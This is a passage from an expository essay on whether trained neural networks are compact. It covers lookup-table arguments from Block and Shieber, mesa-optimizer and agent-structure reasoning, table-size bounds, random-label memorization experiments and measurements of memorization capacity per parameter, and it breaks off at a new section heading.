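# Are trained neural networks compact? Memorization capacity, simplicity bias and arguments from size to internal structure

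## What do compactness arguments claim, and what must be true of a network for them to apply?

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers step by step until the network's outputs on a collection of examples are close to the right ones. No programmer writes the rule that the finished network follows, and the rule is hard to read off the weights. If a network plays good chess, an observer who sees only its moves cannot tell whether it looks ahead through possible moves or, as is possible at least in principle, contains an enormous list of positions with a good move for each.

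Compactness arguments use a program's size to narrow down how it could work inside. A list takes more room as it gets more entries. If a game-playing program plays well in more positions than it has room to list, it must work out at least some of its moves. Philosophers reasoned this way about imaginary talking machines long before anyone applied the idea to neural networks. The argument is hard to apply to modern networks because it requires a small network, and they are enormous.

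### Terms

A *policy* is whatever maps a system's inputs or observations to its outputs or actions. Even a thermostat has a policy, but the policy of interest here is usually a trained network. A *lookup table* is a program that stores and retrieves a separate answer for each input, with no computation shared between entries. *Internal structure* means parts that a mechanism reuses across many inputs to produce its outputs. A calculator's multiplication routine is one example. World models (parts that represent how the environment behaves) and planners (parts that compare possible actions by their likely results) are much more specific kinds of internal structure.

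The *description length* of an object is the number of bits needed to specify it in a given code. A string that repeats "01" half a million times is a million bits long when written out, but one line of code can print it. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No algorithm can compute this length for every object. Any program that produces the object gives an upper bound, but a shorter one may exist.

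Most strings of bits can't be compressed much. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. Most functions can't be compressed much either. A function that answers yes or no for every 20-bit input has about a million inputs, so its table of answers is about a million bits long, and for nearly all such functions no program is noticeably shorter than the table. So a policy that is right everywhere and has a short description computes an unusual function.

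### The argument in steps

Written out as premises and conclusions, the argument runs:

1. The policy performs well on a large number n of different inputs.
2. A lookup table that did equally well on those inputs would need at least B(n) bits, and B(n) grows with n.
3. The policy has a description shorter than B(n) bits.
4. Therefore the policy is not a lookup table, and it produces at least some answers through computation that different inputs share.
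5. Doing this well through shared computation requires structure of a particular kind, for example a world model or a planner.
6. Therefore the policy contains structure of that kind.

Testing can establish premise 1, and premise 2 is mathematical. The disputes are about premise 3, a claim about the network, and premise 5, a claim about the internal structure of compact programs. Someone can accept everything through step 4 and still think the network contains very little meaningful structure.

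### From talking machines to trained networks

The lookup table entered philosophy as a counterexample to the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) argued that no amount of behavior guarantees intelligence. He imagined programmers who list every string of sentences that a person could type within an hour and keep those in which one party's contributions make sense. A simple machine stores these strings on tape. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine searches for strings that begin with A, B, C, and the process repeats. Block judged that this machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would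 hold a sensible conversation on any subject for an hour.

Block raised the problem of size himself. He took an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, supposed (arbitrarily, as he admitted) that 10¹⁵ of them mean something, and allowed a hundred sentences for an hour's test. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a conceptual claim about intelligence, even if nobody could build it. He also thought that engineers could save a good deal of space by storing the strings as a branching tree, restricting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, or combining a few small trees with some conversational tricks. But he conceded that such savings only postpone the combinatorial explosion, because the point of the machine is "to substitute memory for intelligence".

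Block also considered a definition of intelligence with a size condition, under which the system must avoid an exponential explosion of search. In a reply that matters for premise 5, he described a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. Its apparatus need not grow as the conversation gets longer, but he still thought it was arguably not intelligent. Unlike a lookup table, this computer has plenty of internal structure, but the structure is that of a physics simulator rather than something that resembles thinking.

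In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) accepted Block's logical point but objected to the size of his machine. He proposed that sensible conversation shows intelligence if the system manages it without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, and argued that an ordinary test can establish this. He used an interactive proof, a protocol in which a verifier asks a prover random questions until she is convinced, with a small chance of error that she can calculate. Suppose a judge picks k of all possible conversations at random and the machine responds sensibly in more than three quarters of them. If the machine could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance of this result would be below e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for k = 100 and about 1 in 10²⁷ for k = 1,000.

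So a modest sample supports a conclusion about a vast space of conversations that nobody held. A table of only the sampled conversations would be small, because its size grows in proportion to the sample, but a table covering half the space grows exponentially with conversation length. Shieber then estimated the maximum possible storage. With one bit in every Planck volume, a region far smaller than any particle, the observable universe holds about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounded up to 10²⁰⁰. The base-2 logarithm of that figure is roughly 670, and English carries about one bit per character, so a table the size of the universe could cover only about 140 words of conversation, or less than a minute of speech. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) later calculated a limit of 36.6 seconds, or about 27 seconds after allowing for the time signals need to cross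 the store. A store one mile in radius, at a terabit per cubic centimeter, could cover 5.6 seconds.

The same arithmetic sets a much tighter limit on a neural network, whose size is known. A trillion weights of 16 bits each come to 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. The base-2 logarithm of that is about 44, which at Shieber's rate is nine words of English. This is enough to show that no existing network can be a table of sensible replies to everything a user might type. But a network might still store the answers to its training examples and handle new inputs with some simple rule for reusing them.

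*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) applies the argument to trained networks and considers, in addition to size, training's tendency to favor less complicated models. The paper is about *mesa-optimizers*, learned models that themselves search through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on some objective. One reason it gives for expecting such models is compression. Some tasks require a very complicated policy, and a search procedure is a short way to specify complicated behavior. For example, a list of every turn in a single long maze has a high description length, while a general method for solving any maze is fairly short. A training process that selects for short programs might therefore produce a general maze solver even if the training data contained only one maze.

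Hubinger and colleagues appeal to compactness in two ways. The first is through *capacity*. A model's size sets a hard limit on how complex a function it can represent, so training for performance will fit as much as possible into the available space. The second is through *simplicity bias*, a tendency toward functions that score low on some measure of complexity, even when the model has room for more complex ones. They list explicit penalties on the weights and implicit effects of the network's architecture as possible causes of this bias. They present these arguments as theory, not measurement, and say it is less clear how strongly realistic training selects for optimizers than how strongly a hypothetical search for the shortest source code would. They add that a penalty on running time would push the other way, because it would favor answers computed in advance over search at run time.

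*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) makes a related claim formally, using algorithmic information theory to support the statement that policies which nearly maximize reward have a short description length. Roughly, one can specify such a policy by stating the goal and adding an instruction to find whatever achieves it. But this result concerns the shortest program with a given behavior. A trained network with the same behavior may be a far longer program, so premise 3 does not follow from the result.

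### A filter on policies

The agent-structure problem is the question of whether systems that behave like agents must also be built like agents. Much of the discussion takes place on the forum LessWrong, whose *Agent-Structure Problem* page lists posts from 2019 to March 2026. Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) is the most explicit attempt to turn the compactness argument into a theorem.

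In Altair's setting a policy and an environment take turns. At each step the environment sends an observation, the policy updates its memory and returns an action, and the environment changes in response. A function perf(π, t) scores how well policy π has done by step t across a whole class of environments. One then throws out every policy that scores below some level r. Lookup tables survive this first cut, since for any policy that does well there could be a table with the same behavior. The second cut is a cap on description length:

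POL(t, r, n) = { π : perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n }

Here n is the cap in bits. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations, so the number of rows grows exponentially with time. With one-bit observations, a table covering 40 steps needs about a trillion rows. A cap therefore rules out tables once there are enough steps, while still allowing programs that compute their actions.

Both settings can go wrong. If n is too small, nothing that performs well is left, so Altair requires the cap to be at least the length of a true agent. If r is too high for the time allowed, again nothing is left, so he replaces it with δ, the distance from ideal performance. The hoped-for theorem then uses a function struct(π), which runs from 0 for a table to 1 for an ideal agent with a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values. It would say that every policy left after filtering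 satisfies

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

for some known function ε that shrinks toward zero as the runs get longer and the demands on performance get stricter. In practical terms, someone who knew the number of parameters in a model, how long it had run and how well it had done could state a minimum degree of agent structure. Altair does not call this a conjecture yet, because most of the objects in it, struct included, have a type but no definition.

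Parameter count does put a valid cap on a network's description length, since describing the network takes no more bits than its weights and wiring do, but that cap can be far too loose. The exponential growth in rows also depends on the environments. If they only ever produce a few million distinct observation sequences, a table with a few million rows does perfectly and may fit well under the cap. That is why Altair wants a diverse class of environments. His other reason is that in mazes without loops, the rule "stay against the left wall" always reaches the end without any planning. Alongside the maze example from Hubinger and colleagues, this is a reason for caution about premise 5, because pressure toward short programs could just as well produce the wall-follower as the search algorithm.

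### How small can a table be?

Premise 2 requires a number, and Alfred Harwood derived one in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) for a program of known length inside a black box. He counts a program as a lookup table if it stores some representation of each input and each output and searches the list for a match. The entries may be encoded, as long as the program can tell them apart.

Let the table have M cells, half of them inputs and half outputs. Some strings may occur more than once, because several inputs can share an output. Say that distinct entry i occurs nᵢ times, so that the nᵢ add up to M, and that its codeword has length lᵢ. The table's total length is

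L = Σ nᵢ lᵢ

and the task is to make L as small as possible. Codewords cannot all be short. If a program is to read them one after another without separators, their lengths must obey the Kraft–McMillan inequality,

Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1.

Think of this as a budget of 1, on which a short codeword draws heavily and a long one hardly at all. The best code spends the whole budget, since otherwise some codeword could be shorter, so one can treat the inequality as an equation and minimize L with a Lagrange multiplier λ. The result is nᵢ = λ ln(2) 2^(−lᵢ) for every i. Summing both sides over i gives M = λ ln(2), and substituting this back gives 2^(−lᵢ) = nᵢ/M. The best length for entry i is therefore log₂(M/nᵢ), and the smallest possible table has length

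L_min = Σ nᵢ log₂(M/nᵢ).

Frequent entries get shorter codewords than rare ones, as in any efficient code. The formula equals M times the entropy of the entries, where entropy is the average number of bits per entry that an ideal code needs. A real table would be longer, because the formula leaves out the programs that search the list and translate codewords back into strings.

Harwood's example is a black box of 10⁶ bits that seems to take a string and add a thousand zeros to the end. If a tester picks inputs so that no string occurs twice in the table, every nᵢ is 1 and L_min is M log₂ M, which reaches 10⁶ at M ≈ 63,000. Half of the cells are inputs, so about 31,500 correct answers rule out a table. The box might still compute some other function that agrees with adding zeros on the inputs tested. Harwood recommends inputs that should lead to many different outputs, because these fill up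 a table fastest, and notes that for a small number of inputs a table may be the shorter program.

### Tables that do not store their inputs

One commenter on Harwood's post asked about a program that applies a hash function (a fixed rule that scrambles any input into a number) and uses the number as an address. Harwood replied that he had meant programs that are "just" tables, and that a program below his bound must contain a feature that captures something nontrivial about the function. This reply fails for hashing, because computer scientists have long known how to store arbitrary answers to a set of inputs without storing the inputs. The method works equally well when the answers are coin flips, which have no structure to capture.

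Such a structure is called a *static function* or retrieval structure. It returns the right answer for every input in a chosen set and may return anything for other inputs. For n inputs with answers of v bits each, the theoretical minimum is nv bits, as *Static Retrieval Revisited* (Hu, Kuszmaul and colleagues, 2025) states. This minimum does not depend on the length of the inputs. *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership* (Dietzfelbinger and Pagh, 2008) was already reducing the small overhead that remained above it.

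When some answers are commoner than others, even less will do. Rosch and Ziegler (2026), in *Consensus for Compressed Static Functions*, build on an idea that makes the reason easy to see. Take a handful of inputs and a long numbered list of random hash functions, each of which gives answer a with probability ρₐ, the share of inputs for which a is correct. Try the functions in order until one happens to give the right answer for every input in the handful, and store only its number. An input with answer a succeeds by luck with probability ρₐ, so it adds about log₂(1/ρₐ) bits to the number that must go into storage. Over all n inputs this comes to

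n·H₀, where H₀ = Σ ρₐ log₂(1/ρₐ),

which is the entropy of the answers alone. Rosch and Ziegler can get as close to this figure as they like, at the price of a longer construction. Apart from small terms, no method can beat it for a typical assignment with those frequencies. A program that does beat it must be exploiting some relation between inputs and answers, and this is just what step 4 of the argument needs.

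A hashed structure can still be considered a lookup table, even though it runs a computation on every input, because the hash functions are unrelated to the function being stored and knowing one answer doesn't help with another. Engineers use the term this way too. The full title of *CARAMEL* (2023), which describes one such structure, calls it a lookup table. The cautious choice is to set B(n) to n·H₀.

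The difference is large where there are few possible answers:

| Inputs and answers | Harwood's bound (bits) | Entropy of the answers (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 inputs, yes and no equally common | 22.9 million | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 inputs, 1% yes | 22.0 million | 81,000 |
| 50,000 images in ten equal classes | 1.05 million | 166,000 |

In Harwood's example, where every answer is different, the cautious bound only doubles the number of test inputs needed, from about 31,500 to about 63,000. For yes-or-no questions, it cuts the size of the smallest table by a factor of more than twenty, and if nearly all the answers are the same, the table has very little to store.

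Other commenters pointed out that a program can mix computation with lookup. For example, it might reduce its input to a remainder after division by ten and then look the remainder up in a ten-row table. Harwood accepted such cases and counted them as partly computing the function. *Learned Static Function Data Structures* (Hermann, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) describes data structures that make this mixture exact. A model predicts how likely each answer is from features of the input, and the code for the stored answer depends on the prediction. Each input then gets its own code, as *ε-Cost Sharding* (2025) explains. The better the predictions, the less remains to store. Falling below n·H₀ is therefore a matter of degree, so a program 10 percent below the bound may still be mostly table.

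### When the table fits

Two separate facts can count against a lookup table. It may be too big to fit in the network, or the network may give right answers on inputs it never saw in training. Harwood's bound relies on size alone. Shieber relied on both, because before he could appeal to exponential growth, he needed a sample of conversations to support a claim about conversations that never took place. Altair mentions a filter that relies only on new inputs, which involves enlarging the class of environments until a finite table lacks the rows it needs and seeing which policies still do well. This filter doesn't require a description length.

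Success on new inputs is strong evidence that a network is not a pure lookup table. A table with no row for an image returns nothing, and a hashed table returns an arbitrary answer, which is right about one time in ten if there are ten equally common classes. A network that classifies 90 percent of 10,000 new images correctly is doing more than looking up stored answers, but it is hard to say how much more. A program could store all its training examples and give each new image the label of the most similar one. It would often be right, and the only computation shared across images would be the measure of similarity. Testers also have to be sure that the test inputs are new, which is difficult when the training data include much of the public internet.

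Many networks are large enough to store a table of their training answers, so their size cannot rule one out. In the example of 50,000 images in ten classes, the smallest such table takes 166,000 bits, and even a table by Harwood's stricter definition takes about a million. A network with a million 32-bit weights occupies 32 million bits. Such a network is *overparameterized*, meaning that it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data. Premise 3 is then false if "description" means the raw weights and B(n) means the number of bits needed to store the training answers. By the cautious bound, the training set would have to grow to about 9.6 million images before its answers took more bits than the weights. Networks trained on random labels do use this spare capacity to store answers that have no pattern.

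There are two ways to defend the premise. One is to find networks whose training data exceed their *memorization capacity*, the largest number of bits of patternless data that a network can be trained to store. This may be well below the number of bits in the weights. If the answers in the training data total more bits than this capacity, a network that gets them right cannot have stored them all separately, regardless of which solutions training favors.

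The other way is to show that networks large enough to store a table tend not to store one. If training favors functions with short descriptions, then a network of 32 million bits might compute a function that can be described in 100,000 bits. Its *effective size*, the length of the shortest description anyone has found for what it computes, would then be below the table's 166,000 bits, even though its raw size is about two hundred times the table's. In that case, a limit like Altair's would need to use effective size instead of the parameter count.

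This second rescue has a gap that the first does not. A short description of a trained network shows that the function it computes is simple, but one must still check that the network computes it in a similarly compact way. For example, a written-out table of x + 1 for the first million whole numbers takes up tens of millions of bits, but a very short program can generate it. The table's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore tiny, even though the table stores every answer separately. Harwood's bound avoids this problem because it applies to the length of the program as it runs.

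## What did training on random labels show?

A network with more than a million weights has room for a table of 50,000 answers, but training might be unable to put one there. The way the units connect, or the way training adjusts the weights, might lead only to solutions that exploit patterns. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training networks on ordinary photographs with random labels, so that one picture of a cat might be labelled "truck" and another "frog". Nothing in the pictures predicts such labels, so a network that gets them right must have stored them.

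### The randomization test

Zhang and colleagues trained each network on the true labels and again on random ones, without changing its size, the training algorithm or the settings. They drew the random labels once and kept them fixed, so each image had the same label throughout training. Most of the experiments used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Two of the networks were small versions of Inception and Alexnet, which are convolutional networks and apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The other two were multilayer perceptrons, a simpler design in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. For the main runs, they switched off regularization, which covers measures meant to keep a network from fitting accidents of its training data.

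| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small Alexnet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All four networks reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images with the true labels, and almost the same with random labels. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor, but accuracy on new images dropped to 10 percent, the same as guessing. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, the larger Inception V3 network got 95.2 percent of the random training labels right, although nobody had tuned its settings for the task.

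Zhang and colleagues also randomized only some of the CIFAR10 labels, each with probability p. The networks fit the training set perfectly at every value of p, and test error rose steadily with p toward 90 percent, the error rate of random guessing. At intermediate values, a network classified many new images correctly even though it had stored thousands of wrong labels. One network can evidently hold both a rule and a list of exceptions, much like data structures that use a model to predict most answers and store the rest.

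The networks also fit the training labels when the pixels of every image were rearranged in the same way, when each image got its own rearrangement, and when random noise replaced the images. Inception began to converge sooner on noise images than on photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do, which makes it easier to give each one its own label.

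Regularization mostly failed to prevent memorization. With weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, Inception and the larger perceptron still fit every random label, and the smaller perceptron fit 99.21 percent of them. Only Alexnet failed to converge. On ImageNet, accuracy on random labels was still 91.18 percent with both weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

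Good performance on new images did not depend on regularization either. With true labels, switching off all regularization lowered Inception's accuracy from 89.05 to 85.75 percent on CIFAR10. On ImageNet, accuracy fell further, from 77.84 to 59.80 percent, but random guessing would score only 0.1 percent. Most of that drop came from removing data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of each image). Restoring augmentation alone brought accuracy back to 72.95 percent.

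### A small network that fits any labels

Zhang and colleagues added a proof that even a shallow network can fit any labels at all. For n distinct examples, each consisting of d numbers, 2n + d weights are enough. The network computes

c(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(a·x − bⱼ, 0), with j running from 1 to n.

The d weights in the vector a turn each example into a single number. We can choose them so that all n numbers differ, sort the examples by number, and place each threshold bⱼ just below the jth example's number and above the previous one. Hidden unit j outputs zero for every example below its threshold and a positive number for every example above it, so the lowest example activates only unit 1, the next activates units 1 and 2, and so on. We can then choose w₁ to make the first answer right, choose w₂ to correct the second without changing the first, and continue until all n answers are right.

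Each CIFAR10 image in the experiments was given to the network as 28 × 28 pixels in three colors, or 2,352 numbers. For inputs of that size, the construction needs 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table. It is close to a lookup table, with one hidden unit per stored example. Its output for a new image depends on which stored images happen to lie near that image on an arbitrary line. The proof shows only that such a network exists, so the experiments were needed to show that ordinary training can also find networks that memorize the training labels.

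### What this refutes and what it leaves open

The experiments refute the idea that standard architectures and training keep a network from storing a table. They also show that, in the compactness argument, we can't infer from a network's size and training performance alone that it computes its answers from some shared structure. Two copies of Inception, one trained on true labels and one on random labels, have the same number of weights, and both score perfectly on 50,000 training images. The inference would apply equally to both copies, but it would be wrong about the second, because its answers have no structure to share.

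Anyone who has the images and the second copy of the network can recover the random labels, so almost certainly no description of that copy, in any code, is much shorter than the 166,000 bits that the labels take up. The same reasoning gives a minimum size of about 11.8 million bits for the network that got 95.2 percent of ImageNet's random labels right.

The result was also a problem for learning theory, because several standard guarantees depend on how well a class of models can fit random labels. Rademacher complexity measures exactly this. It takes its maximum value for networks that can fit any labels, which makes the guarantee empty. In *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 LessWrong post, someone who entered the field as an undergraduate in early 2016 recalls cautious optimism that researchers would find the sense in which realistic networks are simple and derive usable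 guarantees from it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple".

None of this shows how the first copy works. Its 85.75 percent accuracy on new images rules out a pure lookup table, but not a lookup table combined with a rule for similar images. A training method that can produce a lookup table may also produce something quite different when the labels follow a pattern.

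### Learning on real data and learning on noise

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) looked for such a difference in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They compared networks trained on noise, which they treated as examples of memorization, with networks trained on real data.

If a network stores every example separately, no example should be much harder than another. Arpit and colleagues trained a perceptron for one pass through the data, repeated this from 100 random starting points, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples right nearly every time and many others wrong nearly every time. When noise replaced the images, error rates varied between examples about as much as they would by chance. They varied more than that for real images with random labels, which suggests that the network used some shared patterns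 even when the labels were random.

Another experiment measured how much the network's error after a given number of training steps would change if an example from earlier in training had been slightly different. With real data, a few examples had a large influence and most had little, whereas with random data nearly all of them had a large influence. This difference remained when every example had its own class, so that the network had to tell all of them apart. Adding examples also lengthened training much more for random data than for real data, where a new example often repeats information from earlier ones.

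In the most informative runs, Arpit and colleagues replaced between 20 and 80 percent of the training labels with random ones and tracked accuracy on unseen clean images. This accuracy peaked before the network had fit most of its training set, then fell as the network fit the random labels. They also measured the share of images for which a change too small for a person to notice would flip the prediction. A high share means that the boundaries between classes wind closely around the data. The share grew during training and rose sharply as the network moved from fitting patterns to fitting noise.

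*Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (Gu and Tresp, 2019) offers an explanation for this order. Similar images with the same label push the shared weights in the same direction, so the weights move quickly, but the pushes partly cancel when the labels are unrelated. In the paper's experiments, training on random labels therefore began with a slow "hunting stage" before the network started to fit, while training on true labels had no such stage.

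Networks learn patterns first, but by the end of training they may still have stored many individual labels. Networks trained on corrupted labels must have done so, since they reproduce the wrong labels they were taught. Arpit and colleagues defined memorization as whatever networks do on noise, and showed that training on real data proceeds differently. They did not measure the networks' description length, and the complexity of class boundaries is only a rough stand-in for it. They also qualified Zhang and colleagues' claims about regularization by showing that well-chosen dropout limited accuracy on random labels while hardly affecting accuracy on real test images.

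### What memorizing networks do with new images

Unlike a lookup table, a network trained on random labels also gives an output for images it wasn't trained on. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR10 with the same random labels but different random starting weights. By the end of training, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, each network grew more confident during training, while the networks increasingly disagreed with one another. For any given test image, the predicted label was equally likely to be any of the ten classes, depending on the starting weights. Twenty networks trained on the true labels disagreed little on training or test images.

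We should expect this from a table without a rule, because the stored answers determine the output only on the training images. A hashed table's answer to a new input is arbitrary and depends on the hash functions, so two tables built from the same data with different hash functions agree on every stored input but only by chance on new ones. Neither table indicates that an input is unfamiliar. A network's random starting weights seem to have the same effect as the choice of hash functions.

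The networks' disagreement on new images is evidence against the idea that they act as lookup tables with a shared rule, giving each new image the label of the closest training image by the same measure of closeness. If they did, they would agree on new images even though the labels were random. Gu and Tresp had made the same comparison in 2019. They used an image generator to find pictures that one network assigned strongly to a class, then showed them to other networks. Networks trained on true labels responded almost identically, even across different architectures, but networks trained on random labels did not.

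Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. Networks trained on true labels could agree because they compute the same rule, or because they store examples and treat the same images as similar. On photographs with random labels, networks disagreed somewhat less often than independent random choices would, while on noise images they disagreed at close to that rate.

Attri and Guth also asked whether memorizing networks store their entries independently. If they do, the number of times a network must see an image before it has memorized it should not depend on how many other images there are. In fact the number fell as the training set grew. With a fixed batch size, the passes needed to reach 95 percent training accuracy on n images followed

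t(n) = a + b/n,

with a ≈ 34.7 for random labels and b between 72,000 and 78,000 for every kind of data. That comes to roughly 59 passes for 3,125 images and 36 for all 50,000. Attri and Guth conclude that the network does not learn arbitrary associations completely independently. The formula allows a duller reading as well. Each update used 108 images, so the b term amounts to a fixed cost of about 700 updates, nearly the same for true labels, random labels and noise. That could be a start-up period that all the examples share, after which each needs about 35 presentations however many others there are. Each setting had only one run, and the experiments did not identify a mechanism.

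### Structure in networks that memorize

Networks trained only on random labels still learn something about their inputs. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, proved for an idealized case that the first layer's weights come to vary along the same directions as the data, and observed the effect on real images. In some settings, a network trained on 20,000 randomly labeled images learned a new set faster than an untrained network did. In others it learned more slowly, because its later layers had become specialized to the random labels.

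The effect becomes much stronger with data augmentation, which Maennel and colleagues deliberately left out. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) trained networks on random labels while cropping, flipping, recoloring and blending the images afresh at every step. To see what a network had learned, they ignored its last layers and classified each test image by the true labels of the 20 training images with the most similar internal activations. On CIFAR10, accuracy was 76.2 percent for a network trained on random labels with augmentation, 12.4 percent for one trained without it, and 40.6 percent for an untrained network. The network trained with augmentation still memorized every random label, but almost entirely in its last layers.

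Anagnostidis and colleagues favor an explanation based on compactness. Augmentation turns each image into practically unlimited altered copies, too many for the network to store one by one. They checked this by giving every copy its own random label, and with enough copies per image the network could no longer fit them all within 5,000 passes. When all copies of an image share a label, the network can store less by mapping them to nearly the same internal state and storing one label for it. The researchers confirmed by measurement that the network's internal states had become less sensitive to the alterations.

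Here premise 3 is plausibly true, and shared computation results, consistent with step 4. But that computation is for ignoring crops and color shifts, and the labels still come from a lookup table. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the network's limited capacity that it had learned a rule for the labels, which is a concrete reason to be cautious about premise 5.

### Stored detail in networks trained on true labels

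*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) examines how much detail about individual images a network keeps when it is trained on real labels. The researchers gave every ImageNet training image a second, random label out of 100,000 possibilities. They attached an extra output layer to a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) and trained this layer to predict the random labels, while the rest of the network learned only from the true labels. By the end of training, the extra layer got about 70 percent of the random labels right. It failed when attached to an untrained network. Its accuracy was close to zero when attached after the first block of the trained network, and rose with depth. In a text classifier, accuracy peaked at layer 7 of 12.

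Becker and colleagues interpret this as memorization of a substantial part of the training set. That interpretation needs care, because the extra layer stores the random labels and the main network never received any signal from them. The main network supplies internal states distinctive enough for a simple layer to tell the images apart, and a larger extra layer could recover more labels from the same states. The 70 percent is therefore not the share of true labels that the network looks up. The measure also has almost no correlation (0.08) with an established score that measures whether a network would still classify an image correctly if that image had been missing from training.

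Becker and colleagues then penalized the network for making the random labels predictable. This raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points to 68.5 percent, but lowered it on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class. On a version of ImageNet with some classes made rare, a network trained with this penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. Good performance seems to depend on details of particular examples, at least for rare classes. A network trained on real data may therefore mostly apply general rules where examples are plentiful and act more like a lookup table where they are scarce.

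### The capacity premise after these experiments

Hubinger and colleagues expected limited capacity to push networks toward compact solutions. The CIFAR10 networks were not under that pressure, because they had room for a lookup table and training could fill it. For such networks, any support for premise 3 must come from what training does with a particular set of data.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the ability to fit noise is no obstacle to this. One of his examples is a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power and a penalty that grows with the power. Given points on a straight line it returns a straight line, and given pure noise it fits the noise. A model can thus be able to represent anything and still prefer simple answers when they fit. Wilson's candidate for the missing measure of simplicity is the trained network's Kolmogorov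 complexity, K bits. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For 50,000 random labels in ten classes, K is at least about 166,000 bits, and the square root is more than 1. The bound then guarantees nothing, which is correct because the true error is 90 percent. If a network trained on real labels had a description of 10,000 bits, the square root would be about 0.26. A short description guarantees fairly good performance on new data, but the converse does not hold, so finding out whether a network that performs well has a short description requires trying to compress it.

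Capacity can still affect a network's behavior when there is enough data. Storing 166,000 bits of labels in 1.65 million weights takes about a tenth of a bit per weight. Such a network can therefore hold at least that much, but this result is little evidence of the maximum. The augmentation experiments show that a maximum exists for a given amount of training, and that a network's behavior changes when its data exceed that maximum.

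## How many bits can a network store, and when does its training data exceed that?

Researchers measure a network's memorization capacity by training it on increasing amounts of random data until it stops storing more. The capacity per weight cannot exceed the 16 or 32 bits each weight occupies, but it can be far lower, because training has to reach suitable weights through small adjustments.

### Measuring capacity with random text

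Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on random sequences of tokens. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a sequence. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn independently and with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries log₂(2,048) = 11 bits and each sequence carries 704, and no sequence helps to predict another.

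A method called arithmetic coding turns a model's probabilities into a code in which a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Someone guessing blindly needs 11 bits for every token. If training has raised the probability of the correct token to one half, that token takes only one bit, and the other ten must come from the weights. Over a training set of N sequences, the stored information is

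M = Σᵢ (704 + log₂ p(xᵢ)), with i running from 1 to N,

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the trained model gives to the whole sequence xᵢ.

Morris and colleagues trained each model on datasets of increasing size, for a million steps each time. M equals the full content of the dataset when the dataset is small, then levels off as the datasets grow. The highest M over all dataset sizes is the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters, for example, stored at most 25.1 million bits, the content of about 36,000 sequences.

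Capacity grew almost in proportion to model size, by about 3.6 bits per parameter. The models had one to eight layers and widths from 32 to 256, where width is the number of values passed from one layer to the next for each token. With 16-bit weights, they stored between 2.86 and 3.94 bits per parameter and averaged 3.51. The narrowest eight-layer model and the widest one-layer model stored the least per parameter. With 32-bit weights, the average rose only to 3.83, so most of the bits in a weight don't add capacity. This strengthens compactness arguments considerably, because it lowers the limit on stored answers from 16 or 32 bits per weight to about 4.

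Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement on a model with 2.2 million parameters and got 3.95 bits per parameter. They also tested the trained models on 1,024 random sequences outside the training set. The models compressed each by less than a quarter of a bit, which confirms that the stored bits belonged to the training sequences. The measured capacity rose with training time, from 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps to 3.95 after 256,000, and was still rising by a few percent with each doubling of the number of steps. Such figures are therefore lower bounds on what a network can hold.

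### Capacity for facts

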